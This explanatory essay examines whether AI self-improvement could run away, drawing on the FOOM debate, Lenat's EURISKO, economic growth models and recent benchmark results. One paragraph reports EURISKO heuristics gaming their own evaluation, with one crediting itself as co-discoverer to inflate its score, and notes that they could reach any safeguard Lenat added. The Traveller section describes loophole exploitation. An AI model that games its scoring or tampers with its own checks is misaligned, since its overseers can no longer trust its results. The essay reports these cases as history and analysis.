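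More recent history somewhat supports Hanson. About fifteen years after the debate, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* scored both sides' predictions and judged that Hanson had probably done a little better overall. Most AI projects had converged on similar neural networks, so an improvement made in one usually helped others. Progress had also required enormous computing power, whereas Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind of roughly human ability could run on a 2008 desktop computer. Both findings count against the idea that a small team could pull far ahead with a few clever ideas. They bear less on Yudkowsky's point about brains, because people were still doing most of the designing.

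### AM and EURISKO

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, built programs that did more of the improving themselves. The first, AM, appeared in 1976 and used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to look for interesting ideas in mathematics. *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) describes two of them. One was to define a new concept for the overlap when some, but not all, examples of one concept are also examples of another. AM arrived at the prime numbers by applying this heuristic to ways of factorising numbers and to pairs. The other was to restrict an operation to an interesting subset of its usual inputs. Restricting addition to primes led AM to Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

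AM's progress then slowed. Lenat concluded in *EURISKO* (1983) that AM had been altering short pieces of Lisp code, and that Lisp was so close to mathematics that the altered code often defined another sensible concept. As AM built new concepts on top of old ones, the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and the alterations stopped producing useful concepts. AM needed new heuristics suited to the fields it had opened up. Lenat and Brown describe its inability to find them as its ultimate limitation in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*.

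Lenat built EURISKO to remove that limitation by letting heuristics operate on other heuristics. At first this almost always produced useless rules, because each heuristic contained long stretches of code that a small change would break. Over about six years Lenat split the heuristics into many labelled parts, and the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3. Small changes then often produced something meaningful. In one case, EURISKO generalised a successful heuristic by replacing "and" with "or" in its conditions. The new version was useless, so EURISKO deleted it and generated several rules that would have prevented the mistake. After a trial period, it kept a rule against making that replacement in a heuristic's conditions, and so improved, in a small way, how it improved itself.

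EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller, a science-fiction war game whose players had a trillion credits to spend on a fleet. Each ship had about 50 features with roughly ten options each, giving about 10⁵⁰ combinations before the rules excluded any. Most entrants in the 1981 national tournament brought about 20 large ships with huge guns. EURISKO had simulated many battles, drawn design rules from the results, and settled on 96 mostly small, slow, heavily armoured ships. In a typical first exchange of fire, it lost about 15 ships and destroyed 5, which left it ahead by 81 to 15. It won the tournament, although nobody connected with the program had played the game before. The organisers changed the rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with a fleet of mostly fast, unarmoured ships.

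EURISKO ran for 1,300 hours, and about every twelve hours Lenat went through the results, removing heuristics that looked wrong and rewarding those he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40%, and said neither could have won alone. The game also suited the program unusually well. Lenat acknowledged that EURISKO had found loopholes, not principles of naval design. For example, a hit on a ship's crew cut it to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO put 101 people on ships that needed 99, and the first hit removed only one person and left enough crew to run the ship. *Replicating Douglas Lenat’s Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques* suggests that the victory may reveal more about the game than about EURISKO, and proposes testing this with standard methods.

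EURISKO did succeed in chip design, where it came up with a compact component for three-dimensional chips that computes two logical functions at once. This briefly made it a tool that helped improve the hardware such tools run on. But it found no powerful new heuristics specific to set theory or number theory, and its changes to the code that controlled its own operation always introduced bugs. One of its new heuristics quickly earned almost the highest possible score because, as Lenat eventually worked out, it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever EURISKO made a promising conjecture. In this early example of the evaluation problem, the heuristics had access to all the code, including any safeguard Lenat might add. He had to put a small part of the program beyond their reach, which left EURISKO less able to change itself.

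Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that EURISKO might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built. He thought it stopped making progress because it lacked insight, the abstract understanding that lets a person solve a whole class of problems. Lenat decided that such programs knew too little, and turned to Cyc, a project to enter a vast amount of everyday knowledge by hand. Hanson found Lenat's theory plausible, while Yudkowsky thought Cyc was a waste of time. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* strongly favors Yudkowsky's view of Cyc, since modern AI systems have not needed it.

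Haase, who partly rebuilt both programs, gives a more specific explanation. A discovery program can keep going only if it can use the concepts it produces as raw material for the next round. AM arrived at numbers through a heuristic that converted any two lists of the same length into identical lists of a placeholder symbol, so that a list of five placeholders stood for 5. The heuristic worked by recognising a fixed set of changes to the structure of lists, but its own output had no structure left for it to use, so it never fired again. The need for reusable output is easy to overlook because a program can produce an impressive first round of results without it.

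Researchers have done little to test any of these explanations. Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to explain its successes and failures. Some of that work is now possible because the code turned up in a public Stanford archive in November 2023, as White_Flame recounts in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, and seveno4's *EURISKO* gives instructions for running it.

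### The few storms that changed growth

In "Fund UberTool?", Hanson claimed that no more than three storms of mutual improvement had ever had a large and lasting enough effect to change the growth rate of the world economy. Elsewhere he listed perhaps four jumps to faster growth: animal brains about 600 million years ago (long before tools), humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago.

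Hanson thought the timing of the earlier jumps made another one likely within a century, and that output might then double in a week to a month. But he doubted that a single system would suddenly get ahead of everyone else. He put the chance that one hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, while Yudkowsky put it at more than 10%.

Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong list and that farming set too low a standard. Farming may have supported a hundred times as many people, but he doubted they produced a hundred times as many useful ideas, especially before writing. He thought farming mattered mainly because trade required records of debts, which led to writing, and because food surpluses let some people spend their lives on one subject. Hanson answered that by "farming" he meant whatever had raised growth rates about a hundredfold at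 that time, and that writing was unlikely to be the main cause.

The list is weak evidence for either side. It has four entries at most, chosen with hindsight, and the dates and causes of the earlier ones are uncertain. It also leaves out the attempts that failed. What three successes show depends on whether there were ten attempts or ten thousand, and nobody has counted. Hanson himself gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that the pattern would not continue roughly as before.

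### When the designer improves too

Compilers, chip-design software and Engelbart's tools didn't change the designers' brains. An engineer in 2008 had better tools and more knowledge than one in 1960, but didn't think any faster. Yudkowsky therefore objected to extending the trend in chips past the point when machines could do the engineers' thinking much faster. His objection seems right, subject to the bottlenecks discussed earlier.

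EURISKO comes closest to being an exception, because its design methods did change, but it started as a very limited designer. Its record shows that a program's ability to rewrite its own rules can be worth little if it can't tell which changes are good. It can't show what a designer that was competent from the start would do with the same freedom.

Loops that faded may also reveal little about later ones, because a small change can determine whether a loop fades or keeps growing. Like Turing, Yudkowsky drew a comparison with an atomic pile, in his case the first one, which Enrico Fermi's team built from graphite and uranium in Chicago in 1942. Its behaviour depended on *k*, the average number of neutrons from one splitting atom that go on to split another. While *k* was below 1, the team could pull out a control rod and watch the radiation rise and then level off, as it did several times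 on the day of the test. When *k* reached 1.0006, the radiation kept doubling every two minutes, whereas at 0.9994 it would have levelled off again.

Yudkowsky acknowledged that the comparison is loose. Splitting one uranium atom is much like splitting the next, but nobody can make the same improvement to the same line of code twice, so *k* for a self-improving system could only be an average that changes over time. Even so, we would expect a long series of loops to level off below a threshold, whether or not a better designer would cross it. Fermi had calculated that the pile would become critical between the fifty-sixth and fifty-seventh layers, so he didn't have to guess from the earlier ones. The history of compilers, chips and EURISKO provides no such figure for a loop in which AI systems do the designing.

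## Mathematical models of self-improvement

Since history provides no such figure, economists have tried to work out what it would depend on. Most of their models include two opposing effects. Better AI systems can do more research, but each further improvement is harder to find.

### The growth equation

In the simplest model, a single number *A* stands for the ability of AI systems, and its rate of increase depends only on its current level:

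d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*^*r*

Here *k* is a constant and *r* is the power to which *A* is raised. If *r* is 1, a system that is twice as good improves twice as fast, and *A* grows exponentially, like money earning compound interest at a fixed rate. If *r* is below 1, growth is slower than exponential. If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and *A* becomes infinite after a finite time.

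The equation implies that each doubling takes 2^(1 − *r*) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the next nine go as follows:

| *r* | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten (a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.5 years | 20 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.3 | 8 weeks | 4.7 years |
| 2 | 17 hours | just under 2 years |

If *r* is 1.3, *A* becomes infinite after about 5.3 years, but this would be hard to predict from the early doublings. The second doubling takes ten months if *r* is 1.3 and fourteen months if it is 0.8, a difference that would be easy to miss in noisy data.

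The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is not sure whether anyone in the field believes that *A* would really become infinite. But if growth stopped only after *A* had risen a millionfold, the equation would still describe most of what happened.

### Duplicated effort and harder ideas

Nobody can observe *r* directly, so economists build it up from parts that they have some hope of estimating. Many start from a model of technological progress that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

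d*A*/d*t* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

*L* is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant for the productivity of each researcher. The other two parameters, λ and β, represent effects that slow progress. λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated effort. When λ is below 1, doubling the number of people working at once less than doubles progress, because some of them do the same work and all of them have to coordinate. β is greater than 0 and allows for ideas getting harder to find.

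With a fixed number of researchers, *r* is 1 − β, which is always below 1, so progress slows down. Jones argued that technology had grown steadily because better technology supported a growing population, which supplied more and more researchers.

AI could supply them much faster. Suppose that AI systems do all the research, that *C* is the computing power available to run them, and that *A* is the amount of research they do with each unit of it. Then *L* = *C* × *A*, and putting this into Jones's equation gives

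d*A*/d*t* = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(1 + λ − β)

If *C* stays fixed, this is the simple growth equation again, with *r* = 1 + λ − β. Growth explodes if λ is greater than β and fades if λ is smaller.

Suppose that λ is 0.8. When *A* doubles, the AI workforce doubles, which by itself would multiply the percentage growth rate by 2^0.8, or 1.74. But new ideas also become harder to find. If β is 0.5, this divides the 1.74 by 1.41, so the growth rate is still 1.23 times what it was, and *r* is 1.3. If β is 1.0, it divides the 1.74 by 2, so the growth rate falls to 0.87 times what it was, and *r* is 0.8.

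Ideas get harder to find in both cases, so showing that they do does not rule out an explosion. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2026) reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas fitted a model of this kind and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely, but how much less depends on how large β is relative to λ.

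The ratio λ/β is often easier to estimate than either number separately. It is the return to research, meaning the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. The return is 1.6 in the first case above and 0.8 in the second, and the threshold is again 1. Chip capacity doubled about twenty-one times while research effort doubled about four times, so the return for chips was about 5.

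*A* first stood for ability but now stands for efficiency, so a higher *A* means more artificial researchers of the same quality. Ord calls this a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards it as a rough lower bound, because AI systems could also put some effort into making their successors cleverer.

### The time each round takes

In the growth equation, every improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next. In practice, a better training method doesn't help AI researchers until someone has trained a model with it. Ord therefore replaces the smooth equation with a series of separate rounds, each with a generation time.

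This changes the conditions for a mathematical singularity. If rounds have a minimum length, only a finite number can finish before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so *A* is still finite on that date, however large the gains are. For *A* to reach infinity, the generation times must shrink towards zero quickly enough that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, shrink quickly enough, because they never add up to more than two years. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, don't, because their sum eventually passes any number of years. The gains must also add up without limit, but even a fixed gain in every round is enough for that.

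Ord illustrates this with an example that Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, published in 1985. Computing speed had been doubling about every two years. If AI systems took over the work of making computers faster, each doubling would make those systems work twice as fast, halving the time to the next doubling. The doublings would take two years, then one year, then half a year, and so on. These times add up to four years, by which point computing speed would be infinite.

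Now suppose that each round takes at least three months. The research group Forethought estimated in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that training a leading model takes about that long. The first four doublings take 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 years, or 3.75 years in total, and every later one takes three months. At the end of year 4, computers are 32 times as fast as at the start instead of infinitely fast, and at the end of year 5 they are 512 times as fast. After that, speed keeps growing at a constant rate of sixteenfold a year.

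Sixteenfold growth a year is still much faster than the 1.4-fold a year at which the series began. The floor rules out a mathematical singularity, but change could still be too fast to foresee.

Growth can also keep accelerating without ever reaching infinity. If a quantity starts at 2 and squares itself every year, it goes to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, and after ten years has 309 digits. Its percentage growth rises every year, but the quantity is finite on every date. This can't happen in the smooth equation with *A*^*r*, because any *r* above 1 leads to infinity in a finite time. Ord shows that it can happen in smooth equations of other forms, such as d*A*/d*t* = *A* × log *A*, though only within a narrow range. When rounds have a fixed length, increasing returns normally produce this kind of growth.

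Rising growth rates are enough to show acceleration, one mark of a qualitative break, but they don't show that a singularity is coming. If ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, someone using the standard equation might calculate a date for a singularity. But if the monthly growth rate kept rising by 10 percentage points, ability would increase about 310-fold in a year and never reach a singularity.

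Ord thinks that an explosion might go through several phases. Progress would start at the exponential rate that human researchers can maintain. It would then accelerate as AI systems took over more of the work and shortened the rounds of improvement, settle into a much faster exponential once the rounds could get no shorter, and eventually level off. He acknowledges that some rounds already take only seconds, as when an agent rewrites its own scaffold, the program that connects a model to its tools. But he doubts that an agent could get far by doing this repeatedly with the same model. At the other extreme, developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology might take decades.

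### Whether limited computing power would stop the loop

The equation *L* = *C* × *A* treats research as pure thought, but researchers at AI companies must also test their ideas by training models, which takes a great deal of computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on the final training of models and the rest on experiments.

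How much a shortage of computing power would hold back artificial researchers depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily one input can replace another. If it is below 1, a shortage of either input limits output, however plentiful the other is, while above 1, enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. Suppose researchers and computing power contribute equally at first, and a laboratory gets a hundred times as many researchers with no extra computing power for experiments. If the elasticity is 0.5, its research output almost doubles, and adding even more researchers could never raise it beyond twice its original level. If the elasticity is 2, output rises about thirtyfold.

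Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. One version of their model implied that researchers and computing power are substitutes, while another implied that adding one is nearly useless without adding the other. Past data are therefore compatible with both runaway self-improvement and self-improvement that soon stops.

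Much may depend on how large an experiment has to be. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for an experiment of a given size, so if researchers can learn what they need from small models, a fixed stock of chips would support more and more experiments. But some discoveries may help only in very large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and others suggesting that algorithms for the initial training of models have been improving about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and only 1.5-fold for small ones. As a cheap way to learn more, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

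Computing power need not stay fixed either. Better AI systems bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, considers what would happen if AI spread through the economy and sped up the production of goods and research outside AI. The economist William Nordhaus has looked for signs of such a process in economic statistics. These wider feedback loops could keep AI self-improvement going after it had run short of computing power, but only as fast as companies could raise money and build things.

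### Software, chip technology and chip production

Forethought divides the process into three loops. In the first, AI systems improve the software of AI, including training methods and data. In the second, they design better chips and better ways of making them. In the third, AI systems and robots build more chip factories, which produce more chips. Forethought's rough estimates for each are:

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that progress would accelerate with this loop alone | Room for improvement |
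|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | 50% | 10¹²-fold |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and print chips | 65% | 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | 10⁵-fold with energy captured on Earth |

The chances are judgements about what would happen after full automation, and they leave out regulation and war. The fastest loop is the least likely to sustain itself. Chip production, the slowest, is the most likely to, because copying factories is simpler than having ideas. If robots can build everything in the supply chain, including robots, doubling their number doubles how many more they can build. Any improvement in their design then pushes the return above 1, unless raw materials become too hard to extract.

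The loops can also reinforce one another. In Davidson and colleagues' general model, loops that would each fade alone can accelerate together. Suppose that a 1% improvement in software speeds up progress in software by 0.8% and in chips by 0.3%, and that a 1% improvement in chips speeds up progress in chips by 0.8% and in software by 0.3%. Neither loop could sustain itself, because 0.8 is less than 1, but when both improve by 1%, progress in each speeds up by 1.1%. Forethought therefore raises its estimate of the chance of acceleration to about 75% for software and chip technology combined, and to about 90% for all three loops.

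If only the combination works, the explosion would be gradual, at least at first, because factories take time to build. Even the software loop is slowed by training. Forethought mentions a theoretical top speed at which the effective computing power behind AI would double about every day. If each round of the loop took three months, that speed would require a gain of about 10²⁷-fold per round, far more than the total improvement Forethought thinks is still possible in software. Progress could get that fast only if the rounds became much shorter, which Forethought says could happen.

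### Capability and efficiency

Jones's model treats research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that this can't be right for AI research. The model implies that some number of first-year computer science students would together do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

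Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks that depend on one another. In this model, capability is the share of those tasks that AI systems can do at all, and efficiency is how much they get done on those tasks per unit of computing power. Doing the same task better counts as efficiency, though most people don't use the word that way.

In the long run, improvements in efficiency and capability are useless without each other, and the slower of the two limits the pace of progress. If only efficiency improves, AI systems finish their own tasks ever faster but still have to wait for people to do the rest, which is the bottleneck Thorstad described. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks, with less computing power for each.

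In this model, people always keep some of the tasks, but progress can accelerate if their share shrinks quickly enough. A loop can therefore run away without being fully automated, which is compatible with closure as defined earlier.

Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon to estimate how fast AI capability is growing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines the horizon as the length of task that a system can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR found that the horizon of leading systems had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes a little under half of this growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, he calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that people still have to do.

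These figures give capability a return of 3.45, well above the threshold of 1, with a 95% range of 0.60 to 8.22. Efficiency has a return of only 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. Tadepalli also drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from their plausible ranges. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws, and efficiency had the lower return in 80%. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs and the model omits the computing power that training and experiments need.

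The capability figure is probably less trustworthy than its distance from the threshold suggests. It depends on the assumption that real AI research has the same mixture of short and long tasks as METR's tests, which concentrate on work at a computer. An infinite time horizon would mean only that a system was perfectly reliable at tasks of that kind. Ord points out that such a system could still lack abilities that the tests don't measure, such as creativity or learning efficiently from a few examples.

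The result for efficiency depends mostly on how fast AI systems have been getting cheaper to run at a given level of performance. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for this rate produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. Published estimates of the rate differ about tenfold.

### Estimates of the loop's strength

Several other researchers have estimated the return to software research, and most of their central figures are also close to 1. Davidson and Thomas Houlden put it at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Tadepalli lists estimates of 0.83 from computer chess, 1.26 from computer vision and 1.89 from language models. In a report for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Davidson found that AI software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, which implies a return above 1.

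These estimates depend heavily on what counts as research effort. Eth and Davidson used the number of human researchers as a proxy, and Tadepalli used staff growth at leading AI companies, about 2.4-fold a year. The companies' computing power for experiments has grown faster. If total research effort had tripled every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, Tadepalli's return on efficiency would fall from 1.07 to 0.84, and his central case would change from an explosion to a slowdown.

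Most of the estimates also assume that AI systems already do all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is strong enough now, when AI systems do only part of the research. They trace an improvement once around the loop and measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score.

Better algorithms produce better models, better models increase the amount of research done, and more research produces better algorithms. On past trends, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling research effort doubles algorithmic efficiency (a return of 1), because both have roughly tripled each year. To keep the loop going, a gain of 4.5 points must therefore about double research effort, an increase of roughly 15% per point.

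The second step is the hardest to measure. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. In early 2025, when the best Claude model scored 16 points lower, studies had not clearly found any benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so each doubling of algorithmic efficiency raises research effort by a little under 50% instead of doubling it. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop isn't currently self-sustaining. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop even weaker.

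The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, bases his chart of the loop's strength on their model but reaches a more pessimistic figure. He thinks the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, whereas going from 9% to 15% would take less than a doubling. Much of the difference could come from different estimates of how much AI helps researchers. Technical workers in a METR survey reported productivity gains of 1.4-fold to twofold. Spread over the same 16 points, those gains come to between 2% and 4% per point, and the loop would need to be about three and a half to seven times stronger. Few of those workers were at a leading AI company, though, so their experience may be a poor guide to research at Anthropic.

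Other changes to the inputs push the result the opposite way. The 9% is an average over 16 points. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight, each of those would have been worth about 19%, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the benefit per point to be rising, so the average may well understate its current value. They also cite an estimate that algorithms have improved tenfold a year rather than threefold. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the threshold would drop to about 7% per point, and 9% would be enough. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used by its own coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If so, research effort is growing faster than the model assumes, and the same progress implies a lower return on that effort.

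In their summary for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call its calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. That seems right, because all of these estimates are within a factor of about ten of the threshold, and replacing one reasonable input with another can change the conclusion. The estimates agree more than they appear to, since a loop could easily be below the threshold today, when AI does part of the research, and above it later, when AI does nearly all of it. Naam's figure is evidence that an explosion has not already begun, but it is weaker evidence about what full automation would do.

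The second step also may not strengthen gradually. According to Smith, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics because both fields have answers that a computer can check, and that AI systems went from being nearly useless at mathematics to outperforming the best people within a few years. If Patel is right, a figure averaged over the past two years would be a poor guide to the next two. Evidence that progress inside AI companies has already sped up is also relevant.

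A loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if AI can improve only one of two processes a system depends on, the other becomes the bottleneck, and progress stalls until somebody improves it. Some algorithms also have little room for improvement. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can never become more than twice as efficient on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary rise above the threshold a growth spurt, and they think spurts are likely because AI helps much more with some parts of model-building than with others.

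Even a lasting acceleration might lack what Chalmers called correlation, where gains in one ability bring gains in others, because the loop would keep running if AI systems got better only at improving algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues think such a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than one across all abilities. They think it would probably be concentrated in fields where results are easy to check, such as software and mathematics.

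## Tests of whether AI systems are still task-specific

Whether a loop of self-improvement would stay within a few fields depends partly on how specialised its systems are. Until recently, nearly every famous AI success came from a system that performed one task.

### Systems built for one task

IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched about 200 million positions a second on chips made for chess. It scored the positions using rules its engineers worked out with grandmasters' help, and it could not have played draughts.

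AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned much of its strategy from human games and from playing against itself. But its network took in a Go board and put out a Go move, so learning improved its play without enabling it to do other tasks. AlphaZero used one learning method for several games, but DeepMind had to train a separate network for each. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, but it cannot write about the result.

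A general-purpose model uses the same weights to translate a letter, find a bug in a program and explain a tax form. That breadth might still not amount to general intelligence. Developers train these models on an enormous range of material, and the models could be useless for anything outside it, much as a phone with many apps can do only what those apps were built to do.

François Chollet, whose essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion drew a reply from Yudkowsky, addressed this problem in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Developers can raise a system's skill at a given task to almost any level by adding practice or built-in knowledge, so he thought skill alone reveals little about intelligence. He defined intelligence instead as efficiency in acquiring new skills, allowing for what the system already knew and how much practice it had. Suppose two people who have never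 driven anything like a car take lessons, and one passes the driving test after 20 lessons and the other after 200. They have equal skill, but by this definition the one who needed 20 lessons is more intelligent.

A test of whether an AI system is still task-specific needs tasks that the system has not practised. *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports on fifty unpublished problems in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert up to a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 98% of them right, at an average cost of under $3 each. It can't have remembered published answers, because there were none. But it may have practised on thousands of published problems in the same branches of physics, so the result is weaker evidence of how it would cope with a subject that was new to it.

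### Puzzles and games without instructions

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure intelligence in his sense, and the nonprofit ARC Prize, which he co-founded, now runs them. In the first two versions, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers report record scores only on tasks they keep wholly or partly private, which reduces the risk that a model has seen the answers. People find the tasks easy, and at least two members of the public with no training solved each task in the second version.

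ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a set of simple games with no instructions. Players have to experiment to find out what the controls do and what the goal is. Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models* reports that people could solve every game, while the leading models all scored below 1%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the record had reached 7.8% by July and that Claude Opus 5 then raised it to 30.2%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%.

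ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares Astra with about 500 members of the public. On 96% of levels, Astra took fewer actions than the median person who completed the level. By Chollet's definition, this matters more than whether Astra finished the games, because the number of actions shows how much experience it needed. ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer actions than models even after models began to win.

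Astra achieved 99.9% only with a scaffold that saved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. With ARC Prize's standard scaffold, which passes on only the notes a model writes, its best score was 62.7%. A model's weights don't change during a game, so anything it works out about the rules has to be stored somewhere else, and better storage raised Astra's best score by 37 percentage points. In a separate set-up that allowed it to run code, Astra also wrote its own tools. For one maze game, it wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and predict patrols' movements.

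The scores in ARC Prize's *Results* suggest some caution about what any one version of the test measures:

| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles) | ARC-AGI-3 (games) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 95.8% | 100% |

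Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, score almost the same on the puzzles, but Sonnet's score on the games is 28 times as high. Being good at the puzzles evidently doesn't make a model good at the games. The games may need other abilities, such as exploring, or some models may have mostly learned how puzzles of that style tend to work.

Something similar could by now be true of the games, since keeping particular games private doesn't stop a developer from training a model on thousands of similar ones. ARC Prize doesn't regard Astra's result as proof of artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. It points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

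### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is closer to ordinary work. It consists of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators compare an AI agent's work on each project with what a paid professional delivered. The score is the share of projects in which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

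When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, and 17.9% for Fable 5.1, released about ten weeks earlier. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both score about 21%.

Some of this rise may be due to the stronger scaffolds that the Center for AI Safety gave the later models. Still, few freelancers could do acceptable work in even three or four of these fields. An overall score of 41% could mean about 41% in every field, or nearly 100% in some fields and 0% in others. The second would be much weaker evidence of generality, so it would help to know how the successes are distributed.

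A freelance project also comes with a written brief and ends in a definite product, so the client has already separated it from the rest of the business. Most jobs are less clearly defined. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for employees, not even the two that lead its capabilities index.

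Part of the problem is what Toner calls the gap between capability and reliability. A system that can do something impressive may not be much use unless it does so 95% or 99% of the time. Another part is that models can misunderstand the request. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty telling what the user wanted. These faults can affect any kind of work, familiar or not, so they are better evidence that the models are unreliable than that they are narrow.

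### Protein design

Protein design shows which tasks specialised models still do much better than general-purpose ones. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, general-purpose models design small proteins meant to bind, or stick, to a chosen target. Researchers usually do this with several specialised models. One proposes a shape that fits the target, and another finds a sequence of amino acids that should fold into that shape. Others predict how the sequence will fold and bind, so researchers can discard poor designs before paying a laboratory to make them.

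In OpenAI's main experiment, GPT-6.2 did only the first of these jobs, by reasoning and writing ordinary code. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, reports that a specialised model, SolubleMPNN, chose the sequences and that two others, Boltz-2 and ESMFold2, filtered the candidates. The laboratory tested 322 designs, and 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets. Each of the five targets had at least one successful design, but one target accounted for 18 of the 35.

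The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised model that proposes protein shapes, reported a success rate of 19%, according to *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Success depends heavily on the target, so comparisons with this figure are rough. OpenAI's newest internal model scored 43.7% on a computer test of shape design, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion, but nobody has yet confirmed those designs in a laboratory.

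General models can also design protein sequences. When OpenAI gave its model known shapes and asked for new sequences to match, 85% of the designs for one target bound to it, as did 62% for another. But predicting a whole protein's shape from its sequence, as AlphaFold does, is still far beyond them. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, OpenAI's best internal model averaged 0.38 and ESMFold2 averaged 0.93. Faisal adds that OpenAI itself says memorised structures may have raised some of its scores on other computer tests.

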